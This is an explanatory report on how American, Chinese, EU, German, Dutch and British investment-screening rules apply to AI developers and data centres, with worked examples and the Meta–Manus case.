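The two public disclosure rules would reveal little about the campus example. The campus company trains no models, so it has nothing to file in New York, and it has no listed shares. The federal Corporate Transparency Act would have required many private American companies to report to the Treasury anyone who owned 25% or more, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The Gulf fund could therefore own 30% of a $10 billion AI site without its name appearing in any of these public records.

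## American and Chinese limits on money for each other's AI companies

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies. Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology and AI. China worries that American owners will take its AI companies' technology and staff abroad. In 2026 it undid one American takeover and reportedly told leading AI companies to refuse American investors.

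### Who must follow the American rules

The American rules are Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They rest on an August 2023 executive order in which President Biden declared a national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies. President Trump renewed the emergency on 3 August 2026 in a Federal Register notice.

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to every "US person". The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone who is in the United States. An American investor must report its foreign subsidiaries' notifiable investments and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. A fund's investment adviser counts as its parent, so a Californian adviser has these duties for a Cayman Islands fund even if all the fund's money comes from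 Europe.

Individual Americans who work for foreign investors may not direct or approve a deal that would be illegal for an American company. To recuse herself from such a deal, an American partner at a Singaporean fund must stay out of the recommendation, the deal documents and the negotiations as well as the vote.

The rules apply to investments in a "covered foreign person", meaning a person or company from a country of concern that works in one of the listed technologies. For now, China (including Hong Kong and Macau) is the only country of concern. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, main place of business or legal seat is there, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of its votes, board power or equity, wherever it is incorporated. A holding company elsewhere can also be covered if it has a stake in such businesses and they account for more than half of its revenue, profit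 or spending.

The American outbound rules set no minimum stake and have no test of control. Buying 0.1% of a Chinese model developer is a covered transaction even if the shares carry no vote. The rules also cover buying convertible debt, lending on terms that give the lender a share of profits or a board appointment, forming a joint venture, and building a new (greenfield) operation in China that would work in a listed technology. By contrast, CFIUS usually can't review greenfield investment in the United States.

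An American investor in a foreign fund must follow the rules if the investor knows that the fund will probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies and the fund then does so. A university endowment that invests in an American venture fund has no such duty, because the fund is itself a US person and must comply.

### Which AI models make an investment notifiable or prohibited

An investor may go ahead with a notifiable deal but must report it, and may not make a prohibited deal. For AI companies, how a deal is classified depends on how much computation was used to train the target's models and on what the models are for.

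| Treatment | Training computation | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | The developer designs the system only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use |
| Notifiable | More than 10^23 operations | The design allows for those uses among others, or the developer intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |
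| Outside the rules | 10^23 operations or fewer | None of the above |

A model has to meet the test in only one column. An investment is notifiable if the company's model controls warehouse robots, however little computation was used to train it. An investment is prohibited if the model was trained above the upper threshold, even if the developer sells it only to schools. That threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 that New York uses to define a frontier model.

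To estimate training computation, an investor multiplies the number of chips by each chip's average speed and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer used 2,000 chips for 60 days, and each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second on average. The total is about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the investment would be notifiable. With 6,000 chips running at the same speed for 90 days, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^25 and the investment would be prohibited.

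An investment that would otherwise only have to be notified is prohibited if the target is on one of several American blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List. A company that builds on someone else's model counts as an AI developer only if it designs or substantively modifies the model. It usually doesn't count if it adapts the model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use.

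One of the prohibitions bars Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops, installs or sells a supercomputer capable of more than 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, and the volume is that of a hall about 20 metres square and three metres high.) Roughly 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would be enough. The rule would therefore cover many companies that install AI clusters in data centres, even if they trained no models.

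The Treasury expects investors to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" into these facts, and may treat one that doesn't as if it had known them. The Treasury considers what the investor asked, which warranties it sought, whether it checked public and commercial databases, and whether it ignored warning signs such as evasive replies. If an investor learns after closing that a deal was covered, it has 30 days to report it.

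### What investors may still buy

Most exceptions are for passive investments, because the programme mainly targets the advice and contacts that come with American money, as Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) explains. Americans may buy publicly traded shares on any exchange, so a pension fund can own part of a Chinese model developer listed in Hong Kong. Americans may also hold Chinese AI companies through index funds and other funds registered with the American securities regulator. A limited partner in a foreign fund is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund is bound by contract not to use the partner's money for covered deals.

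None of these exceptions applies if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. The rules would therefore cover even listed shares if they came with a board seat.

Another exception lets an American buyer acquire every Chinese-held interest in a company, if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. Employees may accept shares as pay, and investors may honour binding commitments made before 2 January 2025. The Treasury can also exempt a particular deal as being in the national interest, with or without conditions.

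### What a notification contains

An investor must notify the Treasury no later than 30 days after closing a notifiable deal. It doesn't need permission, and it may hear nothing back except an automatic acknowledgement. The notification covers:

- the investor, its ultimate owner and a chart of its structure after the deal;
- the commercial reason for the investment, its total value and how the parties calculated that value;
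- the investor's resulting share of equity, votes and board seats, with any option or commitment to invest more;
- the Chinese company's ultimate owner and corporate structure, and the name and title of every director, officer and other manager;
- the listed activities that the company carries out, and the known uses and users of its products.

The list includes the manufacturing generation of any chips but has no separate entry for a model's training computation. An investor would have to give that figure when explaining why the deal is covered. The investor must also keep supporting documents, including pitch decks and side letters, for ten years. The Treasury keeps these filings confidential on much the same terms as CFIUS filings.

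The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its outbound investment programme, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The notifications came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The number doesn't show how many deals investors dropped or failed to report.

The maximum civil penalty for an unreported deal is $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the deal's value, whichever is greater. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake, and a wilful violation is a crime. The Treasury imposed its first penalty, of $200,000, on Amidi, the parent of the Silicon Valley start-up accelerator Plug and Play. In April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested about $92,500 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that makes AI for robots, and nobody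 had notified the Treasury.

National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) says the Treasury found the Amidi deal through its own monitoring and announced the penalty on 7 October 2026. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) dates the fine to July, perhaps because the Treasury imposed it before announcing it. The fine was more than twice the investment, so a small deal doesn't guarantee a small penalty.

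### What the COINS Act and the proposed rule would change

Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act gives the programme its own legal basis, so it no longer has to depend on an emergency that the President renews each year. The act also requires the Treasury to issue new regulations by 13 March 2027. The Treasury proposed them, as a new Part 851, on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. Part 850 remains the law until the final version takes effect, and the new rules would not apply to deals made before then.

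The list of countries of concern would grow to include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, this would have little practical effect because sanctions already stop most American investment in these countries. Russia could become an exception. KSAT reports that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury published its proposal. If sanctions eased further, the outbound rules would become a more important barrier.

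The most important change for AI is that the Treasury would abolish the thresholds. An American could not make a covered investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. The proposal calls these "super intelligence" systems only because a September 2026 executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

The definition includes applications, robots and self-driving vehicles that run on AI. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), a company that "enhances or extends the capability" of another company's model, for example by building an agent on top of it, would count as a developer. So could a holding company that only sets strategy for an affiliate's AI work. The main exception is for internal, non-commercial use of an off-the-shelf system. The firm concludes that the ban would probably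 apply to most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product.

The Treasury's reason is that no single measure now separates advanced models from others, and that it has become harder to tell what a model is for. Both points are sound. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, or let a model do more computation for each question, and the total computation used in training would reflect little of either. An army can also use a general-purpose model as easily as a bank can.

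Still, the proposed ban is much wider than the problem, because it would treat a company that sells a restaurant-booking assistant like one that trains a near-frontier model. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the act doesn't require this. Congress allowed the Treasury to set technical limits for both notifiable and prohibited AI. The Treasury would also lose a regular source of information on which Chinese AI start-ups are raising money and who runs them, because investors report notifiable deals but don't make prohibited ones.

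Under the proposal, the Treasury would prohibit investment in biotechnology and in more kinds of chip, including the fastest memory for AI processors. Investors would have to report stakes in makers of certain fast connections for high-performance computing. The proposal also covers hypersonic weapons and vehicles.

**Which companies count as Chinese.** The Treasury would look more closely at who runs a company, and would cover it if a person from a country of concern had the power to direct its management or policies, by contract or otherwise, without owning half of it. The company's principal place of business could be either its headquarters or the place where it does most of its work, so a company with an American headquarters could be covered if its main operations were in China.

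The exceptions for listed shares, registered funds and limited partners who commit up to $2 million would remain. The exception for business development companies (American investment companies that lend to and buy into smaller firms) would end. Banks that underwrite a stock-market listing could hold shares temporarily. A limited partner would have to check what a fund already owns, because buying into a fund with existing Chinese AI holdings might be a covered deal.

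The proposal would also add an exemption for investments of up to $50,000 over 12 months. According to Holland & Knight, it covers only notifiable deals, so it would not help AI investors, because no AI deal would be notifiable. KSAT instead describes the whole proposal as applying only above $50,000.

Notifications would have to include information that the Treasury now usually requests afterwards. Americans at foreign funds would have to consider notifiable deals as well as prohibited ones. For the first time, a party to a deal could ask the Treasury whether the deal is prohibited, but only after a binding document set out the main terms. The Treasury could decline to answer, and a favourable reply would not prevent a later penalty, so an investor would still need its own legal analysis.

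Members of the public could send the Treasury confidential evidence that a company is covered. The Treasury has raised the possibility of a public database of covered companies, as National Law Review notes, but has no current plan to publish one. Officials have separately discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters report that Holland & Knight cites.

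### One fund under both sets of rules

In an invented example, a Californian venture fund wants to pay $30 million for 3% of a private model developer in Hangzhou. The developer is not on any American blacklist and sells a general-purpose chatbot. It trained its largest model on the 2,000 chips described above, using about 4 × 10^24 operations.

Under Part 850, the developer is a covered foreign person because its headquarters are in China. The fund then asks how many chips the developer used and for how long, and whether any customers are military or intelligence agencies. The model's training compute falls between the two thresholds, so the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing. If it fails to notify, the penalty could reach $60 million. Under the proposed rule, the fund could not invest at all.

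Small changes to the facts would alter the result under the current rules but almost never under the proposed ones:

| The fund's investment | Part 850, in force | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million for 3% of the developer | Legal if the fund notifies the Treasury | Prohibited |
| Another $10 million after the developer trains a model with 1.9 × 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
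| $30 million in a different developer, whose only model took 7 × 10^22 operations and has no listed use | Legal with no filing | Prohibited |
| $30 million in a company that sells an agent built on an unmodified third-party model, with no listed use | Legal with no filing | Prohibited |
| $40,000 in the original developer | Legal if the fund notifies the Treasury | Prohibited |
| Shares in the original developer, bought on the Hong Kong exchange after it lists | Exempt if the fund gets no special rights | Exempt on the same condition |

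The fund could keep its original 3% after the developer trained the larger model, because the rules apply to new acquisitions. But it could not use a contractual right to buy new shares to maintain that percentage, so its stake would shrink with each later funding round.

Timing would matter even more if the fund had bought a convertible note instead of shares, because Part 850 treats buying the note and converting it as separate transactions. The fund might lawfully buy the note while the developer was below the upper threshold and later be barred from converting it. According to National Law Review, the proposed rule would not apply to the conversion of notes acquired before it takes effect. A fund that buys a note this winter could therefore apparently convert it next year, when buying the same shares directly would be illegal. The Treasury may close that gap in the final version.

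### China's controls on American money

The Hangzhou developer would also need to consider China's own review of foreign investment, which operates under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, runs the reviews with the Ministry of Commerce. A foreign investor must file before investing any amount in a defence business, or before gaining actual control of a business in fields such as important information technology, internet services and key technologies. Control can come from half of the shares, or from a smaller stake that gives the investor major influence over management, finances or technology.

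Chinese officials have 15 working days to decide whether a case needs review, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 for a special one, which they can extend. The parties may not complete the deal during this time. Officials can forbid a deal, attach conditions, or order an investor to sell what it bought and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The Chinese measures cover new projects as well as acquisitions, so they would apply to an American company that set up its own AI laboratory in Shanghai.

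A venture fund that buys 3% of a developer doesn't normally gain control, and the measures would not usually require it to file. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*, the NDRC has gone further and directly told several private companies to reject American money in their funding rounds. They included the model developers Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun, as well as ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. China plans to require government approval before technology companies accept American capital.

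The report relies on unnamed sources, and a private instruction has no published thresholds, exceptions or deadlines. American investors can calculate whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, but they can't check whether a Beijing start-up has received such an instruction. If the report is right, China is already keeping American funds out of some of the companies the Treasury most wants to stop them from financing. The proposed American ban would then make the most difference to smaller Chinese companies, which may not have received the instruction.

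China has also tightened its rules on money and technology leaving the country. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July. Companies need approval to transfer or use abroad any goods, technologies, services or related data that are subject to Chinese export controls. Toyo Keizai's *中国政府が対外投資への監督強化へ* (2026), a Japanese version of an article by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, says the aim is to control the loss of technology in strategic industries such as AI and electric vehicles. The rules also affect companies that move technology and staff abroad. Both articles link the rules to Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus.

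### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks, such as research or building a website, with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had Chinese founders and offices in China, and built the agent largely on other companies' models. In May 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for the company, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

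The US Treasury then asked Benchmark about the investment, according to press reports. The legal question was whether Butterfly Effect had modified other companies' models enough to count as an AI developer. The inquiry had not led to a fine for Benchmark by the time the Treasury issued its first penalty under the programme, to Amidi, more than a year later. The proposed rule would leave little doubt, because it would count building an agent on top of someone else's model as development.

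After the round, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated. China Money Network describes the move as a way around the American restrictions. Moving its legal seat, headquarters and main place of business would have removed some of the grounds for treating Manus as Chinese. But the restrictions still cover a Singaporean company if Chinese citizens own at least half of it, so the move would have worked only if the founders and other Chinese shareholders together held less than half.

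In late December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. American outbound investment rules were a smaller obstacle to this deal than to Benchmark's minority stake, because they make an exception for buying out every Chinese owner. Meta could use this exception if no Chinese ownership or covered Chinese business remained afterwards. The exception makes sense from an American point of view because a complete takeover brings the technology under American ownership and ends the flow of help to a Chinese company.

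For the same reason, Beijing regarded the takeover as worse than a minority stake. According to The Decoder, critics in China said it handed valuable AI technology to a rival. The authorities opened an investigation into possible illegal foreign investment and technology exports, and in April 2026 the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the deal. By then Meta had owned or been acquiring Manus for about four months.

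By 12 August Manus had announced that it would operate independently again. It said it would delete user data generated after 29 December 2025 to meet regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions, and it told affected users to back up their work. Returning shares and deleting data is much easier than reversing what Meta's and Manus's engineers learned from each other in the meantime. An order to undo a deal therefore gives less protection than a review before closing, and it also burdens customers.

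Manus's move to Singapore changed its legal nationality, but Beijing still had power over it. The founders were Chinese and the company had done its early work in China, so officials could treat taking the technology abroad as an export. Meta also had reason to comply, whatever a foreign court might have said about jurisdiction, because Chinese exporters buy a lot of advertising on its platforms. A smaller buyer with no business in China might have resisted, but Beijing could still have put pressure on the founders.

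Manus is a single case, and a company that left before it had built anything valuable might fare better. But both governments have since made a similar move harder. A founder now needs Chinese approval to take controlled technology from Beijing to Singapore. If the Treasury adopts its proposal, American venture funds could still be barred from investing in a relocated company that Chinese citizens direct, even if those citizens own much less than half of it.

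## Screening rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan all decided in 2026 to change how they screen investment, but most of the new rules do not apply yet. To compare them, suppose the state-owned Gulf fund in the campus example also wants 30% of the votes and a board seat in a company that owns one 40-megawatt data centre, rents space to several AI developers and has no government tenants. Whether the fund has to file depends on the country and, in Britain, on the year.

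### The EU's common minimum

In the EU, national governments decide whether to allow a foreign investment. Some have had no screening law, so an investor could buy a company in one of those countries and use it to reach the rest of the single market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* requires every member state to screen foreign investment. It came into force on 16 July 2026, but its main provisions apply only from 17 January 2028. Deals that are complete or under review on that date remain subject to a 2019 regulation, which lets governments exchange information and raise concerns but doesn't require them to screen.

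From 2028, a foreign investor will need authorisation before it completes an investment in an EU company that:

- makes, develops or sells military goods or dual-use items (civilian products with military uses);
- works on semiconductors, quantum technology or certain kinds of AI;
- is active in transport, energy or digital infrastructure, if the member state considers the company critical;
- extracts, processes, recycles or stockpiles strategic raw materials;
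- runs a central part of the financial system, such as a payment system;
- runs voter databases or voting systems.

This list is a minimum, and member states may keep or adopt wider rules, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). They may also set their own voting thresholds, since the regulation contains none. The regulation covers any investment that gives the investor "effective participation in the management or control" of the company, but not purely financial holdings.

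An investor can have effective participation without control if it can materially affect the company's commercial policy, for example through votes, board seats or contracts. The regulation's preamble also mentions leverage from supplier relationships. A foreign cloud company that bought 5% of a European model developer could therefore count as an active investor if the developer trained all its models on that company's machines. The Gulf fund's 30% stake and board seat would almost certainly qualify.

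Each EU government makes its own screening decision. Other member states can send comments and the European Commission can issue an opinion, but neither can block a deal or force a government to block one. The government must give the comments and opinion due consideration and, if it disagrees, explain why within seven days after its decision takes effect.

### The test for AI developers

The regulation covers a company that researches or develops AI technology for either of two purposes. The wording in its first annex is precise in some places and loose in others:

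- general-purpose AI models, or AI systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or AI systems based on such models.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A model has systemic risk if it is among the most capable, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk. The current American outbound rules use the same figure as their main threshold for prohibited investments.

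A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* calls this scope reasonably narrow, but adds that much depends on how member states implement it. The scope is narrow for the models themselves, because few European companies train models with more than 10^25 operations. It is broader for "AI systems based on such models". Read literally, that phrase covers a booking agent that a five-person company in Lisbon builds on a leading American model with systemic risk, so a foreign investor would need authorisation to take a seat on the company's board. The Treasury's proposed outbound rule reaches similar companies in China.

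The space and defence test is also hard to apply. A general-purpose model that writes good software can help to develop almost anything, including a missile's guidance code, so most such models are "suitable" in the ordinary sense. Governments could limit the test to models that a developer has adapted or marketed for military use, but the text doesn't require this. A developer in Paris and one in Warsaw could therefore train similar models but have their investors treated differently.

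A company that only uses AI falls outside both parts of the test because it does no research or development. The semiconductor rule is broader and also includes production. It explicitly covers the design of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, along with chip-making equipment and materials.

### The test for data centres

The regulation has no specific test for data centres. Foreign investment in a data-centre company needs authorisation only if the company belongs to the digital infrastructure sector and its government considers it critical. The government must decide this through a "risk-based targeted assessment" of the company's services, with national security and vital functions of society in mind. The preamble gives cloud providers and public communications networks as examples of companies to assess. It doesn't mention landlords that supply only space, power and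 cooling, although the examples are not exhaustive.

An investor can't tell from the regulation whether the 40-megawatt company is critical. Companies should be able to find out, if necessary by asking the screening authority. But governments must reassess their lists regularly, so the answer may change between funding rounds. A new tenant, such as a hospital network, could change it.

A company can also come under the rules through the AI test. If the data centre's owner trained a model with systemic risk there, a foreign investor would need authorisation even if the building was not considered critical.

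### Investors that already have a European company

Foreign investors often buy through a company in Luxembourg, Ireland or the Netherlands. The 2019 regulation covers only investments that a foreign investor makes directly. The new one also covers investments through an EU company that a foreign investor controls, directly or indirectly. The Gulf fund could not avoid authorisation by buying through a Luxembourg subsidiary, even one it had owned for twenty years.

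The test depends on who controls the buying company. Suppose a Luxembourg fund under German management wants to buy the data centre, and the Gulf fund supplies 40% of its money as a limited partner with no say in its decisions. The Luxembourg fund is then probably an EU investor, and the common rules do not cover its purchase. Mondaq's *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation* notes that some member states also examine purchases by EU investors in which foreigners hold only minority interests. Those states may keep their stricter rules.

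Reorganisations inside a corporate group are exempt if the beneficial owner stays the same, unless the group inserts a new company from a non-EU country that was not already in the chain of ownership. The preamble explains that this company might be legally obliged to give information to the country's intelligence services. Moving the European shares from a Delaware holding company to a new one in Hong Kong would therefore need a new review, even if the beneficial owners stayed the same.

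### How long a European review takes

A government has 45 calendar days from a complete filing to decide whether a deal needs an in-depth investigation. The regulation sets no time limit for the investigation, so its length depends on national law.

Consultation with other governments can take up most of the first 45 days. Because a foreign state controls the Gulf fund, a government that considered the data centre critical would have to notify the other member states and the Commission within 15 days of the filing. The other states then have 15 days to announce that they will comment, and the Commission has 20 days to announce that it will issue an opinion. If the Commission needs no more information, it has 30 days from the notification to issue the opinion, which could therefore arrive 45 days after the filing.

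If the Commission asks for more information, it has 25 days after receiving the answer, and the government normally may not decide the case until that period ends. A government that wants to authorise the deal quickly could end up opening an in-depth investigation mainly to stay within the rules. An investor can reduce this risk by including its ownership charts and sources of finance in its first filing.

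The same notification rule applies to investors that are under EU sanctions, have been refused before by an EU government, or have seriously broken earlier conditions. For other investors, the government notifies its partners only if it thinks another country's security could suffer, or if it opens an in-depth investigation and the target company has subsidiaries elsewhere in the EU or takes part in a listed EU programme. A Canadian pension fund buying into the same data centre might therefore get an answer without the government consulting its partners.

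### Deals that nobody filed

If a deal needed authorisation but the parties filed late or not at all, governments must be able to review it for at least 24 months after completion and to penalise the investor. If a deal falls within a country's screening law but needed no authorisation, a government with grounds for concern can still call it in for at least 15 months and at most five years.

This second power could matter more for data centres. Suppose the Gulf fund buys its 30% in 2028, when the site has no sensitive tenants and the government has not classed it as critical. A year later a defence contractor becomes a tenant. The government could call in the purchase if its national law covers such investments, but it could not do so after five years. CFIUS faces no such deadline for an unfiled deal within its powers.

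Other member states and the Commission can also raise concerns about a deal for up to 15 months after completion if the host government never notified them of it. The host must consider their concerns, attend a meeting if asked, and give written reasons if it still refuses to screen the deal. The Commission can issue an opinion on several investments taken together, for example when one investor buys stakes in data centres in four countries and each government sees only a small purchase.

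### What makes an investor risky

When they assess a deal, governments look first at what it could affect. The regulation's list includes critical technologies, critical infrastructure, the supply of essential inputs, sensitive data and nearby military sites. They must then consider the investor, including whether:

- the investor, its owners or its affiliates are likely to pursue a foreign state's policy objectives, for example by using the investment to coerce an EU government;
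- they are likely to help a foreign state to develop its military or repress its population;
- they have harmed security in a member state before, broken the law, evaded EU sanctions or seriously breached earlier conditions;
- the investor's home country has serious weaknesses in its rules against money laundering and terrorist financing;
- the law there obliges people or companies to share information for intelligence purposes "without due process or oversight mechanisms";
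- the investor has an opaque ownership structure.

None of these factors names a country, and the rules may not discriminate between non-EU countries. But the factor on intelligence laws will weigh most heavily on investors from a few states, above all China. Authorities assess whether an investor is likely to serve a state's policy, and don't count state ownership alone against it. A fund that tells its home public that it buys AI stakes to secure computing power for the country will struggle to present itself in Europe as an ordinary financial investor.

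The regulation is more specific about ownership than American law. An opaque structure is one whose layers of companies, nominee shareholders or similar devices make it hard to find out who owns or controls the investor. When a government notifies a deal, it must give the beneficial owner's name, the investor's ownership structure and, as far as it knows, the source of the money. The beneficial owner is normally a natural person, so the rule could be awkward to apply to a fund that belongs to both a ruling family and a state.

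The Commission must set up a database by July 2027 that records each notified investment and its outcome. All member governments will be able to search it, so Spain, for example, could see that Denmark had turned down an investor. The public will see only anonymous totals.

If a government finds a risk, it must first try to address it with conditions, such as limits on voting rights or access to technology, or requirements to use secure suppliers or keep certain data in the EU. It may prohibit a deal only if no condition or other law would be enough.

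### New buildings

The EU regulation does not require member states to screen a foreign company that builds its own data centre. It defines such greenfield projects as foreign investments but exempts them from mandatory screening. Member states may still choose to screen them, and must follow the regulation's procedures if they do. In the United States, CFIUS has no jurisdiction over most such projects.

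The exemption for new sites is large in practice, because much of the money for AI in Europe will go into them. A Gulf fund that paid €1 billion for part of an existing critical site would need authorisation everywhere in the EU, while one that spent €10 billion on a new campus would need it only where national law requires it. The only reason given in the preamble is to leave governments free to decide. Another plausible reason is that countries compete hard for new data centres and did not want a common rule to slow them down. The security argument for the distinction is weaker, because although buying an existing site gives the investor tenants and data immediately, a new campus may hold the same kind of tenants within two years.

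### One site, two national thresholds

In Germany, a foreign investor must file for investment screening before it acquires 10% or more of the votes in an operator of critical infrastructure. Under the *KRITIS-Verordnung*, the ordinance that defines this infrastructure, an installation is critical once its contribution to a service the public depends on reaches a set threshold. For a data centre that rents out space, the threshold is 3.5 megawatts of contracted capacity, down from 5 megawatts before 2022.

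The Netherlands screens data centres under its telecommunications law, with a much higher threshold. The Staatsblad's decree *Besluit ongewenste zeggenschap telecommunicatie* (2020) covers data-centre services with a capacity of more than 50 megawatts. Screening also requires the investor to acquire what the law calls predominant control. According to the bill text published by the Raad van State, the government's legal adviser, at least 30% of the votes is enough, and the law adds together the votes of people who act in concert.

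The Gulf fund would therefore have to file its purchase in Germany but not under the Dutch law. The site is more than eleven times the German threshold, and even a 10% stake would require a filing. In the Netherlands, the fund's 30% stake is just enough for predominant control, but the site is 10 megawatts below the threshold, so the fund could buy the whole company without filing under that law.

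Three additions to the Dutch rule could bring the same site within it:

- **Other holdings.** The decree adds together all the data centres that the investor or its group controls in the Netherlands. If the fund already controlled a 15-megawatt operator, the total would be 55 megawatts and it would have to file.
- **Other services.** If a company offers several services, the decree divides each by its threshold and adds the results. The data centre scores 40/50, or 0.8. If the company also hosted 80,000 websites with Dutch addresses, against a threshold of 400,000, it would score another 0.2 and reach the required total of 1.
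- **Sensitive customers.** There is no minimum size for a data centre that serves the intelligence services, the defence ministry, the national counter-terrorism coordinator or the national police.

(The decree's formula divides the number of websites by "400.000 miljoen", or 400 billion. This must be a slip, since the threshold elsewhere in the decree is 400,000.)

The Dutch government set the threshold at 50 megawatts because it judged that losing 6% of the data-centre services on which the Dutch internet relies would endanger national security. In June 2020 the trade association put the capacity of multi-tenant data centres at 838 megawatts, and 6% of that is about 50. At the time the threshold covered roughly the four largest operators. The government also considered floor space, racks, servers and annual consumption, but chose power capacity as the measure most likely to last. That was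 a good choice for AI, because a rack of AI chips uses many times more power than an ordinary one. The 50-megawatt figure has become less suitable, because it represents a smaller share of the market as the market grows.

The Dutch decree covers only data centres with several tenants, and the German category covers only services to the public. A 400-megawatt hall in which a developer trains its own models could therefore fall outside both, although the theft of model weights from it might do more damage than a failure at an ordinary commercial site. From 2028, the EU's AI test will cover the developer if its model has systemic risk. Germany already requires filing for a 20% stake in some AI companies, but its list describes harmful uses, such as automated cyberattacks and surveillance, and sets no computation threshold.

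The German threshold may change. A ministerial draft (*Referentenentwurf*) of 26 May 2026 would replace the present ordinance. Bundestag papers provide for the present one to lapse once the new one is in force, with matching changes to the foreign-trade rules. It isn't clear whether the government has adopted the draft. VSW-Bundesverband, a German corporate security association, asks in its *Verordnung zur Bestimmung kritischer Anlagen* for a lower data-centre threshold than the draft contains. A lower threshold would bring in many small sites but make no difference to a 40-megawatt one.

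The EU regulation will not require Germany and the Netherlands to use the same threshold. Each can decide which data centres are critical, and Germany may keep screening more than the minimum. The regulation will affect their timetables, though, because it will allow only 45 days for the first phase. The Dutch minister has eight weeks to decide, which can be extended by six months, and Germany has two months, so both initial periods are too long.

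### Britain: filing by sector, whoever the buyer is

The United Kingdom screens deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Filing is mandatory in 17 areas of the economy, and the government can impose conditions on a deal, block it or unwind it, according to Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act* (2026). The duty to file applies to British and foreign buyers alike, though the government can treat them differently when it judges the risk.

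The duty to file applies each time a buyer's shares or votes in a company in one of those areas rise above 25%, above 50%, or to 75%. A smaller stake may count if its votes can pass or block every kind of company resolution. If a buyer completes a deal without the approval it needed, the deal is void. The Gulf fund could stay below the 25% threshold by buying 24%, but the government could still call in that purchase if the stake gave the fund material influence over the company's policy.

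The Act also covers purchases of assets, including land, software, designs and algorithms. Filing is voluntary for these, but the government can call them in for review. It could examine a British developer's sale of model weights to a foreign buyer. CFIUS probably couldn't examine such a sale by an American developer. A foreign company doesn't have to file to build a new data centre, but the government could call in its purchase of the land, for instance if the plot overlooked a military base.

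### The British changes of March 2026

A British data centre falls within the mandatory areas mainly when it works for public authorities. The 40-megawatt site has no such customers, so the Gulf fund would not have to file today. That will change under the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), in which ministers decided on 12 March to cover all third-party-operated data centres and certain cloud and managed-service companies. A site that a company runs for itself would apparently remain outside the data-centre category.

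Several respondents to the government's consultation had asked for a minimum size. The government refused because a threshold might leave out small data centres that do critical work, and because one investor might buy many sites that were each below it.

The Dutch decree addresses both points by adding up an investor's holdings and ignoring size when the customer is a security service. A British threshold could have worked the same way. But the Dutch list of customers is short, and would leave out a 5-megawatt site on which a hospital group or a bank depended. The British rule will cover such a site, though it also requires buyers to file for every small commercial data centre in the country, most of which pose no risk.

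For AI, law firms and businesses complained that the government's draft of July 2025 would catch routine activity. The government agreed to leave out:

- the use of AI systems for routine business, including systems not sold to consumers;
- the use of AI that a company licenses from someone else;
- some modifications and tests that are part of ordinary deployment.

The British AI category will in most cases apply only to companies that create or modify AI systems. The government also promised to tie its rule on testing more closely to security concerns. Some respondents had wanted a threshold for computing power, but the announced changes don't include one. The British definition will therefore depend on what a company does to an AI system, while the EU's depends partly on how powerful the model is.

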